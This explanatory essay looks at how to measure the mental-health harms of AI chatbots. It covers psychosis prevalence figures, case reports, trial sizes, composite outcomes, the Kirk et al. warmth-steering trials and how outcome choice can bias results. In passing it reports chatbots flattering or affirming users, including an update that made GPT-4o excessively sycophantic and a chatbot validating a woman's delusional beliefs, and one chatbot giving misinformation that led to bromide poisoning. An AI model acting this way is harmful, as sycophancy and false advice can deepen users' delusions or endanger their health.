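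| | Vanderbilt: 0.013% | OpenAI: 0.07% |
|---|---|---|
| People | Patients in mental health care | Everyone active on ChatGPT |
| Period | More than three years | One week |
| What counts | Diagnosed psychosis and a note about chatbot use that worsened it | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |
| Source | Clinicians' notes | Users' messages |

The difference in period alone makes the comparison meaningless. The Vanderbilt study covered about 176 weeks. Over that period, the share of ChatGPT users showing signs could be from 0.07%, if the same people showed them every week, to about 12%, if different people did each week. This range is roughly five to 950 times Vanderbilt's figure.

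Converting the hospital's figure to a single week would still leave it at around a fiftieth of OpenAI's. Vanderbilt recorded about one new case every six weeks. If each lasted four months, the median length of symptoms in the Human Line Project reports, about three of the 215,712 patients (0.0013%) would have been ill in any given week.

This gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong, but neither can be used to confirm the other. OpenAI's includes false alarms and people whose illness is unrelated to ChatGPT, while Vanderbilt's leaves out everyone whose clinician didn't mention a chatbot. The Danish study found 38 patients out of 53,974, or 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's figure only by coincidence. Its cases accumulated over nearly three years and include people with eating disorders.

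Comparing the two hospital studies is more reasonable. The 11 Danish patients with delusions are 0.020% of the total, which is fairly close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. But both figures depend on what clinicians happened to write down, so their similarity may reflect note-taking more than any effect of chatbots.

The 0.013% is a share of all patients in mental health care, although Bergson and colleagues describe it as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis. If 5% of those patients had a psychotic disorder, the share among people with psychosis would be 0.26%, twenty times as high.

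### What case reports can establish

Most of the cases the public has heard about come from the news. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Suicide was the most common outcome, in 35 of the 61 entries with complete information. The abstract calls these entries cases, but there were only 36 cases, so the entries must be articles, and a suicide covered in ten of the articles would be counted ten times.

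The outcome was fatal in 19 of 21 entries about minors and in 17 of 35 about adults. This doesn't mean that chatbots are more dangerous for teenagers. Newspapers rarely report on a teenager who felt worse for a month and then recovered, and 42 of the 45 articles with information about legal action mentioned a lawsuit.

The articles also left out much that a doctor would want to know. More than half gave no information about the person's mental health history, and only four of the 71 mentioned any other explanation for what happened. The main evidence was usually chat logs or screenshots, and it was a police or medical document in only one of the 61 entries.

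A well-documented case can still be good evidence that a chatbot's advice led to an illness. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* describes a 60-year-old man who became paranoid and started hallucinating after he replaced table salt with sodium bromide because of misinformation from a chatbot. Bromide poisoning has known psychiatric effects and doctors can test for it, so they can check each step from the advice to the illness.

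Cases of delusion are seldom so clear. The same review describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she was communicating with a dead relative. Her chat log is strong evidence that the chatbot told her she wasn't crazy, but weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without it, because she had also gone two nights without sleep and was taking stimulants. Her symptoms later returned when she kept using AI after coming off her antipsychotic medication, and either could explain the relapse.

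Collecting more cases doesn't solve this, because many people would become ill anyway. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies from around the world and found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 *person-years* (one person-year is one person followed for a year, or twelve people for a month). If that rate applied to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, about 240,000 of them would develop a psychotic disorder every year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anybody. Many would have had long conversations with it beforehand. Case reports can give early warning and help show how harm might happen, but researchers need a comparison group to find out whether chatbot users become ill more often than they otherwise would.

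### How many people a trial would need

For rare events, investigators can estimate the size of a trial from the rates in the two groups:

person-years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r₀ is the rate without the chatbot and r₁ the rate with it. If the chatbot doubles the rate from 26.6 to 53.2 per 100,000, the formula gives about 88,000 person-years per group. A four-week trial would therefore need 1.15 million people in each group. About 24 people in the comparison group and 47 in the chatbot group would develop psychosis for the first time during the trial.

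The invented trial has 123 person-years per group, so the investigators should expect about 0.03 first cases of psychosis in the comparison group. Even if the chatbot doubled the risk from the first day, there would be a 91% chance of no first cases in either group. The trial can provide some evidence about average loneliness, but almost none about whether the chatbot causes psychosis.

Increases are easier to detect in more common events and in people at higher risk. *Household income and first psychiatric hospital admissions among children and adolescents* reports 34,387 first admissions for any psychiatric reason in 22.4 million person-years. *Prognostic Factors for Adulthood Psychosis in Adolescent Psychiatry Services* reports 2,003 new cases of psychosis in 229,111 person-years among people who had been psychiatric patients as teenagers. The table shows what a study would need to detect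 a doubling of each rate.

| Event | Rate per 100,000 person-years | People per group, four weeks | People per group, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychosis, diagnosed in hospital | About 10 | 3.0 million | 231,000 |
| First psychosis, diagnosed anywhere | 26.6 | 1.15 million | 88,000 |
| First psychiatric admission, children and young adults | 154 | 200,000 | 15,300 |
| First psychosis, former adolescent patients aged 18 to 30 | 874 | 35,000 | 2,700 |

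(The top row assumes that 38.3% of new cases receive their diagnosis in hospital.)

A year-long trial with 2,700 people per group is feasible, but it would be hard to justify asking former psychiatric patients to chat with a companion chatbot every day to see whether more of them become psychotic. Asking half of the former patients who already chat daily to cut down would be easier to justify and would test much the same thing.

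All these numbers depend on how researchers find their cases. Jongsma and colleagues found that studies using population registers, which cover a whole health system, reported rates of one large group of psychotic disorders almost ten times as high as studies that counted people arriving at particular services. That estimate is very uncertain (2.7 to 31.8 times), but researchers clearly can't compare the rate among chatbot users in one kind of record with a background rate from another.

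### When nothing happens

If a company tests its chatbot on 1,000 people and none of them becomes psychotic, the risk may still be above zero, with a 95% upper limit of about 3 per 1,000. This limit comes from the *rule of three*. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

With 106 users, as in the Therabot trial, the upper limit on the risk of an event that nobody suffered is 2.8%. With the 1,600 users in the invented trial, it is 1.9 per 1,000. Only about 0.02 people per 1,000 would normally develop a first psychosis in four weeks, so finding no cases among the 1,600 would still be compatible with a chatbot that raised the risk about ninetyfold. To rule out a risk of more than one in 10,000, investigators would need 30,000 users without a case.

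The rule also assumes that the investigators would have noticed any event. If they lose contact with 200 of the 1,000 people, the limit for the remaining 800 rises to 3.75 per 1,000. The rate among the other 200 is unknown, and some of them may have stopped responding because they were in hospital.

A single event is also hard to interpret. If one person in the invented trial's chatbot group developed psychosis, the investigators should look into it. But even if the chatbot were harmless, there would be a 3% chance of at least one case in that group, so if thirty companies ran such trials of harmless chatbots, about one would probably see a case by coincidence.

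### Designs that could work

Researchers can recruit enough people by linking chatbot accounts to users' *health records*, with their consent. The 88,000 people needed for a year-long study are only about one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. The main weakness is that people choose whether to take part, and somebody who is becoming paranoid is unlikely to let a technology company match their conversations to their hospital file. A company could also give a new safety feature to a random half of the users who agreed to linkage and compare hospital admissions between the two halves. This would be a true experiment, but it would test the feature rather than the chatbot as a whole.

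In a *case-control study*, researchers find people who have had a first psychosis, choose similar people who haven't, and compare the two groups' earlier chatbot use. If 30% of the comparison group chatted every day, and daily chatting doubles the odds of psychosis, then about 46% of the patients will have too. Around 140 people in each group are enough to detect this difference, compared with 88,000 in the linked study.

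The groups also have to be similar in other ways that affect the risk, such as age, sex and income. In one set of British primary care records in *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis*, men aged about 21 to 40 had a rate of 96 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 21 for women aged about 63 to 81. If young men also use chatbots more, a comparison that ignores age and sex will make chatbots look dangerous. In the study of household income, boys from the poorest tenth of households had about four and a half times the admission rate of boys from the richest tenth.

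Memory is another problem, because patients and families searching for an explanation may remember chatbot use that healthy people forget. Account logs avoid this, but they don't establish whether heavy chatbot use led to the illness or the illness led to the use. Psychosis often develops over months, during which people may sleep badly, avoid their friends and chat all night because they are already becoming ill. Researchers can look only at chatbot use from before the first symptoms, but they will then miss any harm done by the conversations just before the crisis.

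In a *self-controlled study*, researchers compare different periods in the same person's life. Suppose 300 people each went into hospital once during a year, and each had eight weeks of heavy chatbot use and 44 weeks of lighter use. If 80 admissions fell in the heavy weeks and 220 in the lighter ones, the rate was ten a week against five, so the risk was twice as high during heavy use. Genes, childhood and income can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both periods. A manic episode that began before the heavy chatting could explain it, which is a serious weakness for studying the outcome that worries people most. Researchers can check whether late-night messaging or video streaming also rises before admissions. If it does, heavy chatbot use may be only an early symptom.

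Changes that users didn't choose are more informative. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. In the reports to the Human Line Project, most harms with a known date began between April and September of that year, which would be consistent with the update causing harm. However, Morrin and colleagues note that this may just reflect growing use. The survey also opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered harms from the previous few months most easily. With linked records, researchers could check whether admissions among ChatGPT users rose after the update and fell after its withdrawal, compared with admissions among users of other chatbots.

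Registries could fix the under-recording. *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes another search of the NHS trust's existing notes, which can find only what clinicians wrote down. If clinics asked every new patient the same questions, whether or not anyone suspected a chatbot was involved, researchers would at least know how many patients used one. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* offers a possible set of questions, covering how and why people use AI, how attached they are to it, and how it affects their sense of reality, risk and functioning. Olisaeloka and colleagues would also ask whether heavy use coincides with sleeplessness, intoxication or acute stress. Clinics would need to put the same questions to patients without psychosis, because finding that 60% of people with a first episode of psychosis use a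 chatbot every day would mean little if 60% of other patients of the same age did too.

### Combining events

Investigators can also get more events by counting anyone who suffers any of several, such as an emergency visit, an admission, a suicide attempt or death. This is a *combined* or *composite outcome*. It makes a trial smaller, but the commonest event dominates the result, and it is usually the least serious. Here is an invented example with 50,000 people per group, where each person counts once, under the worst thing that happened to them:

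| Worst event in the year | Comparison group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric emergency visit | 1,000 | 880 |
| Psychiatric admission | 75 | 85 |
| Suicide attempt | 50 | 60 |
| Death by suicide | 5 | 10 |
| **Any of these** | **1,130** | **1,035** |

The combined outcome is about 8% less common in the chatbot group, a difference that is barely statistically significant. A company could truthfully announce that its chatbot reduced serious psychiatric events, even though every event except the emergency visit was more common in the chatbot group. Deaths were twice as common, but there were so few that this could easily be chance.

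A combined outcome works best when its parts are about equally serious and the chatbot is likely to push them all in the same direction. Emergency visits meet neither condition. They differ in seriousness from the other parts, and a good chatbot might increase them by sending more people to hospital, while a bad one might reduce them by persuading people to stay at home. Investigators should choose the parts before the trial, leave out any event that is as likely to be a benefit as a harm, and always report each part separately. Here, the separate rows show that 120 fewer people had an emergency visit as their worst event, which would lead readers to ask why, and whether some people who stayed at home should have gone.

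## How the choice of outcome changes the measured effect

When one study finds different effects on two outcomes, the difference usually comes from the outcomes themselves, because the users, the chatbot and the comparator were the same. In the student trial at UBC, for example, chatting with a bot eased negative mood but not loneliness. Two larger trials in the UK produced at least four different results.

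### A warm chatbot and a cold one

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues report these trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied *relationship-seeking* AI, which jokes, claims to have feelings and behaves as if it cares about the user. To control this behaviour, they trained a *steering vector*, a list of numbers they could add to the internal activity of the open model Llama 3.1. Adding it made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. In simulated conversations, asking the steered model to change its tone had little effect, so participants probably couldn't undo their assignment.

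In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of warmth, from −1 to +1. They also randomised the topic (emotional and personal matters, or debates about UK policy) and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered another survey about five weeks later.

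The table gives results from the main trial. Every row except the one on topics compares people who had a warm version (above zero) with people who had a cold one (below zero). A dash means the main text gives no interval.

| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking the AI | Rating after every conversation (0–100) | +7.4 points | 5.4 to 9.5 |
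| Finding it helpful | Rating after every conversation (0–100) | +0.2 points | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Momentary mood | Rating before and after emotional conversations | +2.5 points of 100 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Distress at parting | Agreement with one statement, every week (0–100) | +6.0 points | – |
| Saying goodbye to the AI | A choice at the end of the study | No significant difference | – |
| Emotional health | Combined questionnaire score after the month | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
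| Social health | Combined questionnaire score after the month | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Emotional health, emotional against political topics | The same combined score | −0.06 SD | −0.11 to −0.01 |
| "Dependency" profile | Each person's trends in liking and distress | One extra per 23 people | – |

A warm chatbot can lift people's mood and also make them sadder to leave it, so a company and a critic could truthfully report opposite effects. Somebody who looked only at emotional health would conclude that warmth makes no difference.

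The different units don't explain this. If distress ratings have an SD of 30 points, the six-point difference is 0.20 SD, well outside the interval for emotional health. However, these results, like those of the MIT and OpenAI trial, don't show how people would have fared without a chatbot.

### How each outcome was built

The mood result comes from only half of the sample, because Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate their mood if they were discussing emotional topics. They asked the others how well informed they felt about the policy they were discussing. The trial therefore can't show whether emotional conversations improved mood more than political ones did, even though emotional health differed between the two groups.

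Distress at parting was measured by how much people agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Someone might agree because they have become attached to the AI, or just because they enjoyed the conversations, as people are sad when a holiday ends. Losing the payment for taking part could also make people sad, but both groups were paid the same, so it can't explain the difference between them.

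The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, yet 44% of people did it. The warm and cold groups did not differ significantly, partly because goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm AI but also fairly common with the coldest one. Comparing the two averages hides this pattern. Some people may also have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

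The "dependency" profile needs the most careful interpretation. Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each person, one in how much they liked the AI and one in their distress at parting from it. A person fitted the profile if their liking fell while their distress rose, however small the changes. This was true of 23.0% of people. The reported odds ratio (1.28) and the figure of one extra case per 23 people imply rates of about 25% with the warm versions and 21% with the cold ones.

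A warm AI could produce more of these profiles just because it is more appealing at first. Suppose one person's liking for a warm AI falls from 80 to 75 over the month, while another's liking for a cold AI rises from 50 to 55, and both become slightly sadder at parting. Only the first person fits the dependency profile, because their liking fell, even though they liked their AI more throughout and were no sadder than the second person. On average, ratings of how engaging the AI was did fall among people with a warm version and rise among people with a cold one.

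The evidence for a difference is also fairly weak. The p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test for an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, and the 95% interval would run from roughly zero to nearly nine extra profiles per hundred people. The result is stronger for people who had both a warm AI and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither (one extra profile per 11 people, p = 0.002). Kirk and colleagues call these figures "numbers needed to harm", which seems premature because the profile is a pattern of ratings, and emotional health was no worse on average with a warm AI.

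### What a combined score hides

Kirk and colleagues measured emotional and social health with 23 questions from four questionnaires: a four-question scale for depression and anxiety, the WHO-5, an eight-question UCLA loneliness scale and the six-question Lubben scale. Many of the answers overlapped, so the researchers used *factor analysis*, which finds groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together and gives each question a weight. This reduced the 23 answers to two scores, which accounted for 55.5% of the variation in the answers.

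The emotional health score consists mainly of wellbeing, depression and anxiety, and the social health score consists mainly of loneliness and contact with other people. But some of the loneliness questions count towards emotional health, so neither score is a measure of loneliness, and readers can't compare either directly with loneliness results from other trials.

Combining scales can also dilute an effect. Suppose investigators in the invented trial average four equally weighted scales that correlate at 0.5 with one another.

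| What the chatbot does | Change in the combined score | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Worsens all four scales by 0.10 SD | 0.13 SD | 980 |
| Worsens loneliness by 0.10 SD and leaves the rest alone | 0.03 SD | 15,680 |
| Worsens loneliness by 0.10 SD and improves another scale by 0.10 SD | None | No number is enough |

With loneliness as the only outcome, 1,568 people per group would be enough in every row. Using the combined score would require fewer people only in the first row, because averaging cancels some of the variation specific to each scale.

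The problem in the second row is realistic. In the deactivation study by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness changed significantly but emotional state and general wellbeing did not, so a single score combining all three might well have shown no effect. Researchers who use a combined score should therefore also report its parts, at least in an appendix.

### An interval that does not fit

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy. The emotional conversations may have done harm, or the policy debates may have done some good. To find out which, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session.

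| A month of conversations, compared with one session | Difference in emotional health | Interval as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional topics | +0.01 SD | −0.04 to 0.07 |
| Political topics | +0.09 SD | 0.08 to 0.25 |

The bottom row can't be right. In a regression like this one, the estimate should lie in the middle of its confidence interval, but the middle of the printed interval is 0.165, and the printed estimate, 0.09, is almost at the bottom.

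The other results suggest that the estimate is about right and the interval is wrong. The single-session trial found no effect of topic, while the month-long trial found a difference of 0.06 SD. The gain from political topics should therefore be about 0.06 SD larger than the gain from emotional ones, or roughly 0.07 SD, which is much closer to 0.09 than to 0.165. If the correct interval is about as wide as the one for emotional topics, it would run from roughly 0.04 to 0.15. Anyone combining this result with others should get the correct figures first, since using the printed interval could nearly double the effect.

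On these figures, Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations with AI may displace something more beneficial rather than harm people directly. That is plausible, but people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. People in the month-long trial also answered the final questionnaires in the same session as their last conversation, whereas people in the other trial had not talked to the AI for weeks. This difference in timing could matter because the UK advice trial found that a chat can change how people answer questions about the past fortnight.

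### Two measures of loneliness in one survey

Two measures of what sounds like the same thing can also produce different results within a single survey. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed over 2,000 adults four times in 12 months. According to PsyPost, between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially in any given period, such as for company or advice on life decisions. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with one question about how emotionally isolated people had felt, and also used a broader scale of social connection.

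| Question | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Did people who felt worse later use chatbots more? | Yes | Yes |
| Did people who used chatbots more later feel worse? | Yes | No significant association |

If the survey had included only the single question, it would have been evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, but with only the broader scale, it would have been evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots and are no worse off for using them.

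One possible explanation is that isolation and connection are different things. Somebody with a large family and a busy social life can still feel that nobody understands them. If chatbots mainly affect that feeling, the single question would detect the effect, but a scale that also covers belonging or closeness might not.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn prefers an explanation based on stability, saying that the effect appears in people's feelings of isolation more than in "their more stable self-image". Scores on a scale that mostly reflects how people see themselves in general will barely change over a few months of chatting. But the broader scale isn't completely insensitive. PsyPost reports that social connection tended to fall after a breakup, although a breakup presumably affects people more than a chatbot does.

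A stable scale can still suit a study of harm, since stable scores made the UK advice trial so precise. Stability is a problem only if the chatbot affects passing feelings but not the rest of the score.

Measurement noise is a weaker explanation. A single question is usually noisier than a longer scale, so noise should have made an effect on isolation harder to find, but isolation is where Folk and Dunn found an effect. Noise in the earlier scores could still have helped produce a false association, as it could in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

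Finally, results for two outcomes can differ by chance. Suppose that in a survey, chatbot use predicts isolation with a coefficient of 0.08 (interval 0.01 to 0.15) and weaker connection with a coefficient of 0.05 (interval −0.02 to 0.12). Only the first is statistically significant, but the coefficients are similar, so there is no good reason to think that chatbot use is related to the two outcomes differently.

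Within one trial, the effect on one outcome can be statistically significant while an equal or larger effect on another is not. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports that the app had a standardised effect of 0.04 on both students' sense of belonging (p = 0.030) and their closeness to their university (p = 0.070). In the deactivation study by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD, which was significant, while satisfaction with social interactions improved by 0.14 SD, which was not significant because the estimate was less precise.

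To show that a chatbot affects one outcome more than another, researchers have to put both outcomes on the same scale and test the difference between the two effects. Folk and Dunn don't report such a test in their abstract, where they describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Their survey is decent evidence that lonelier people turn to chatbots, since the result held for both measures. The evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier is weaker, and would become much stronger if researchers predicted the same result in advance and confirmed it in a second survey.

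### How noise shrinks an effect

Because noise widens the spread of scores, it shrinks an effect in SD units by a predictable amount:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

Suppose the chatbot in the invented trial worsens true loneliness by 0.10 SD. The questionnaire's reliability then strongly affects what the investigators are likely to find.

| Reliability | Observed effect | People needed per group | Power with 1,600 per group |
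|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no noise) | 0.10 SD | 1,568 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 0.09 SD | 1,960 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 SD | 3,136 | 52% |

A single question may have a reliability of only 0.5, in which case the trial needs twice as many people as it would with a perfect measure. With its actual 1,600 people per group, it would miss the harm about half the time. Two identical trials of the same chatbot could easily lead to opposite conclusions about whether it causes loneliness.

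Asking more questions is much cheaper than recruiting more people. If four questions measure the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.5, and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 0.8. The errors often aren't independent, because someone in a bad mood may give gloomy answers to all four. Asking on several days reduces this shared error better than asking more questions on one day.

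Noise can also distort comparisons between outcomes within a trial. If the chatbot worsens loneliness and sleep by the same true amount, but the investigators measure loneliness with 20 questions and sleep with one, loneliness will probably look like the larger problem. Investigators with good estimates of each measure's reliability can make the effects comparable by dividing each observed effect by the square root of that reliability. This doesn't make up for too small a sample, because the confidence interval widens by the same factor.

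### What a cut-off costs

Noise arises when people answer questions, but investigators can also lose information afterwards, by reducing each score to a yes or no.

Suppose that 10% of the comparison group score above a cut-off for depression, that scores follow a bell curve, and that the chatbot raises everyone's score by 0.10 standard deviations. In the chatbot group, 11.9% will then be above the cut-off. Among 1,600 people, that is 190 cases instead of 160. The chatbot's effect on scores is the same whichever outcome is used, but detecting it by counting cases takes almost three times as many people as comparing average scores.

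| How investigators summarise the same 0.10 SD shift | Comparison group | Chatbot group | People needed per group | Power with 1,600 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between means | – | – | 1,568 | 81% |
| Share above the comparison group's midpoint | 50% | 54.0% | About 2,500 | 62% |
| Share above a cut-off that 10% exceed | 10% | 11.9% | About 4,400 | 40% |
| Share above a cut-off that 2% exceed | 2% | 2.5% | About 12,000 | 17% |

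The more severe the cut-off, the fewer people are close enough to it for a small shift to push them over. This is a problem for investigators because most people want to know about severe cases. If the invented trial used the 10% cut-off as its primary outcome, it would have a 60% chance of missing a real effect that a comparison of means would probably detect.

A trial can therefore report "no significant increase in cases of depression" even when its average user got measurably worse. If the trial in this example observed exactly 160 and 190 cases, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to +4.0 percentage points. That range includes zero, but also one extra case for every 25 users.

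Cut-offs still help to describe a result, which here would be one extra case for every 53 people. It makes sense to test the difference between means and report the number of cases alongside it, unless the investigators expect a chatbot to harm a few people badly and have no effect on the rest.

### When a few people bear the harm

If 1% of the chatbot group worsen by two SDs and nobody else changes, the group's mean moves by only 0.02 SD. The hypothetical trial would then have about a 9% chance of finding a significant difference, compared with about 2.5% if the chatbot were harmless.

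Counting the people who get much worse is better, but how much better depends on how many people in the comparison group also get that much worse. The table assumes the count includes all 16 people harmed by the chatbot.

| Share of the comparison group who also get much worse | Expected cases (comparison, chatbot) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40, 56 | 38% |
| 1% | 16, 32 | 64% |
| 0.1% | About 2, about 18 | Over 90% |

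The top row roughly represents a trial that counts every reliable deterioration, since noise alone puts about 2.5% of people over that threshold. Using a stricter definition, or phoning people to confirm that they are in trouble, removes many of the false cases and can raise the trial's power without adding participants. None of this works if the 16 people stop answering, which people in serious trouble may well do.

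The same arithmetic shows how much harm is compatible with a result of "no effect". In the month-long UK trial, the interval for emotional health includes a worsening of up to 0.05 SD. An average worsening of that size could mean that everyone felt very slightly worse, or that 2.5% of people with a warm AI worsened by two SDs while the rest stayed the same. If some users benefited, the number harmed could be higher. Kirk and colleagues note that they studied a general population and that vulnerable users may come to harm.

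An average can also hide differences between ordinary users. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but daily time spent on it made no detectable difference. Perhaps long-standing users have built more of their routines around it. They may also differ from newer users in other ways, such as their jobs, because the researchers did not randomise how long people had had an account.

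### The day of measurement and the period people look back on

The outcomes in the UK trials differed in timing as well as content. Kirk and colleagues measured mood within minutes of a conversation, distress at parting once a week, and emotional health after a month. An effect that lasts an hour will show up only in the mood ratings, and one that takes three weeks to develop could be missing from all the early ratings.

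Several effects changed during the month. After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was four points, so a study with only one session would have found an effect almost three times as large as the one at session twenty. The benefit for mood also shrank. If the decline was steady, the reported trends imply that it fell from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the last.

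Distress at parting rose instead, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. The earlier ratings may have understated their attachment, or people may express more sadness about any ending when it is final. A trial that measured distress only for the first three weeks would have found a much smaller increase.

In the deactivation study, some effects also took time to appear. Zhao and colleagues asked people every day how long they had spent socialising. Averaged over the fortnight, the group without AI socialised more by 0.13 SD, which was not significant, but the difference grew significantly, by about 0.024 SD a day. If it grew steadily, it rose from roughly zero on the first day to almost 0.3 SD on the last, so the average overstates the difference at the beginning and understates it at the end.

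Two weeks after the deactivation ended, the people who had gone without AI for two weeks also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their own choices than the one-day group (0.18 SD each). Neither difference had been significant when the deactivation ended. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these effects may take longer to develop. That is possible, but most people were using AI again by the time of the later survey. The late differences could also partly reflect who was still answering, since 76% of the two-week group responded compared with 66% of the one-day group.

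Suppose the chatbot in the invented trial increases loneliness by 0.025 SD each week. The effect would be 0.05 SD on day 14, when the trial has about a 29% chance of detecting it, and 0.10 SD on day 28, when the chance is 81%. Investigators who measured loneliness only at the halfway point would probably report no effect. If the harm instead came early and wore off as people got bored, investigators who measured it only on day 28 could miss it.

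The measured effect also depends on the period a question covers. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, so on day 28 it covers the second half of the trial. Suppose that late-night chatting begins to disturb people's sleep on day 22 and raises their symptoms by 0.20 SD from then on. The measured effect will be about 0.10 SD if people weigh all 14 days equally, and larger if they mostly remember the last few days. A problem that began on day 3 and was over by day 12 wouldn't show up at all.

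Asking about a longer period captures more events but makes their order harder to establish. PsyPost reports that Folk and Dunn asked people about the previous four months and looked for changes from one survey to the next. If a month of heavy chatbot use made someone feel isolated for the following month, both would usually fall within the same four-month period. The survey would show more chatbot use and more isolation, but not which came first.

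## How a study can be steered to a wanted result, and what prevents it

If a chatbot can look harmless on one outcome and harmful on another, anyone who wants a particular result can get it by choosing the right outcome. Most researchers don't do this deliberately. A team may run a four-week trial because that is all it has money for, or use twelve questionnaires and write about the one that showed an effect. But this can mislead readers as badly as deliberate selection, so the safeguards have to work whatever the researchers' motives.

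### How to find no harm

Suppose a companion chatbot makes its users lonelier by 0.10 SD over four weeks, and the harm builds up steadily. With a perfectly reliable scale, the invented trial has an 81% chance of detecting it. The table shows how that chance falls as the investigators make four choices, each added to the ones before.

| Choice | Average difference the trial would find | Chance of a significant result |
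|---|---|---|
| Full scale on day 28, ordinary users, usual behaviour as comparator | 0.10 SD | 81% |
| Ask a single question with a reliability of 0.5 | 0.07 SD | 52% |
| Ask it on day 14 | 0.04 SD | 17% |
| Recruit healthy volunteers, whom the chatbot affects half as much | 0.02 SD | 8% |
| Compare the chatbot with another that is equally harmful | None | 5% (chance alone) |

Each of these choices has an innocent justification. A single question saves participants' time, and fewer people drop out of a shorter trial. Ethics committees often want investigators to exclude people with mental health problems. Giving the comparison group a second chatbot solves a real problem by keeping the two groups' expectations similar. Together, these choices could still leave a trial with almost no chance of finding the harm.

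Short follow-up is probably the most common of these weaknesses. In the week-long companion experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, one participant reported "really enjoying my talks with 'Jessie,'" according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?* A study of that length can detect enjoyment, but not whether the participant will still be seeing friends six months later.

Rare events offer another route. Suppose that three people in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group go into a psychiatric hospital. The difference is nowhere near significant, so a press release could truthfully say that the trial found "no evidence" of more admissions. But the 95% interval for the ratio of the two risks runs from about a quarter to more than 150. (When nobody at all is admitted, the rule of three gives the largest risk that the trial leaves open.)

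### How to find harm

The simplest way to find harm is to test many outcomes and report the worst. If a chatbot has no effect, each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of showing none. The chance that ten independent tests all show no effect is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one false finding. Some false findings would be benefits, and the chance of at least one false harm is the 22% mentioned at the start.

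Wellbeing outcomes are rarely independent, since lonely people tend to sleep badly and feel low. If each pair of the ten outcomes correlates at 0.5, the chance of at least one false finding falls to about 29%, which is still far too high.

Picking the worst outcome also makes the effect look larger than it is. If there are ten independent outcomes and no real effect on any of them, the worst-looking one will be worse by an average of 0.05 SD in the invented trial. In a trial with 100 people per group, the average will be 0.22 SD, which is conventionally called a small effect and could look like a credible finding in an abstract.

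A study can easily have more than ten outcomes. Five questionnaires given at two time points, each summarised as a mean, a share above a cut-off and a count of people who deteriorated, allow 30 analyses of the same answers. Researchers who try a few of these and settle on the one that gives the result they wanted may sincerely feel that they ran a single test.

Other ways to reach a finding of harm don't depend on chance. A dependence scale with items about daily use will make heavy users look dependent. Counting cases that come to light through publicity can create an apparent epidemic. Suppose that 300 chatbot users in a country develop psychosis every month for unrelated reasons, and that 1% of their families normally report a link with the chatbot. If a newspaper story raises that share to 10%, reports will rise from three a month to 30, although nobody's risk has changed.

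Selective reporting can mislead even when every result is real. After the student trial at UBC, a company could have advertised only the mood result, and a critic could have cited only the loneliness result. Folk and Dunn avoided this by reporting both measures from their survey, which PsyPost describes, even though the broader one weakened their case.

### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten outcomes and the usual threshold of 0.05, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. This keeps the chance of one or more false findings at or below 5%.

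Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. Researchers put the p-values in order and compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose five outcomes have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.300. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01 for every outcome, so only the first result is significant. Under Holm's method the second is also significant, because 0.012 is below 0.0125, but the third is not, because 0.020 is above 0.0167.

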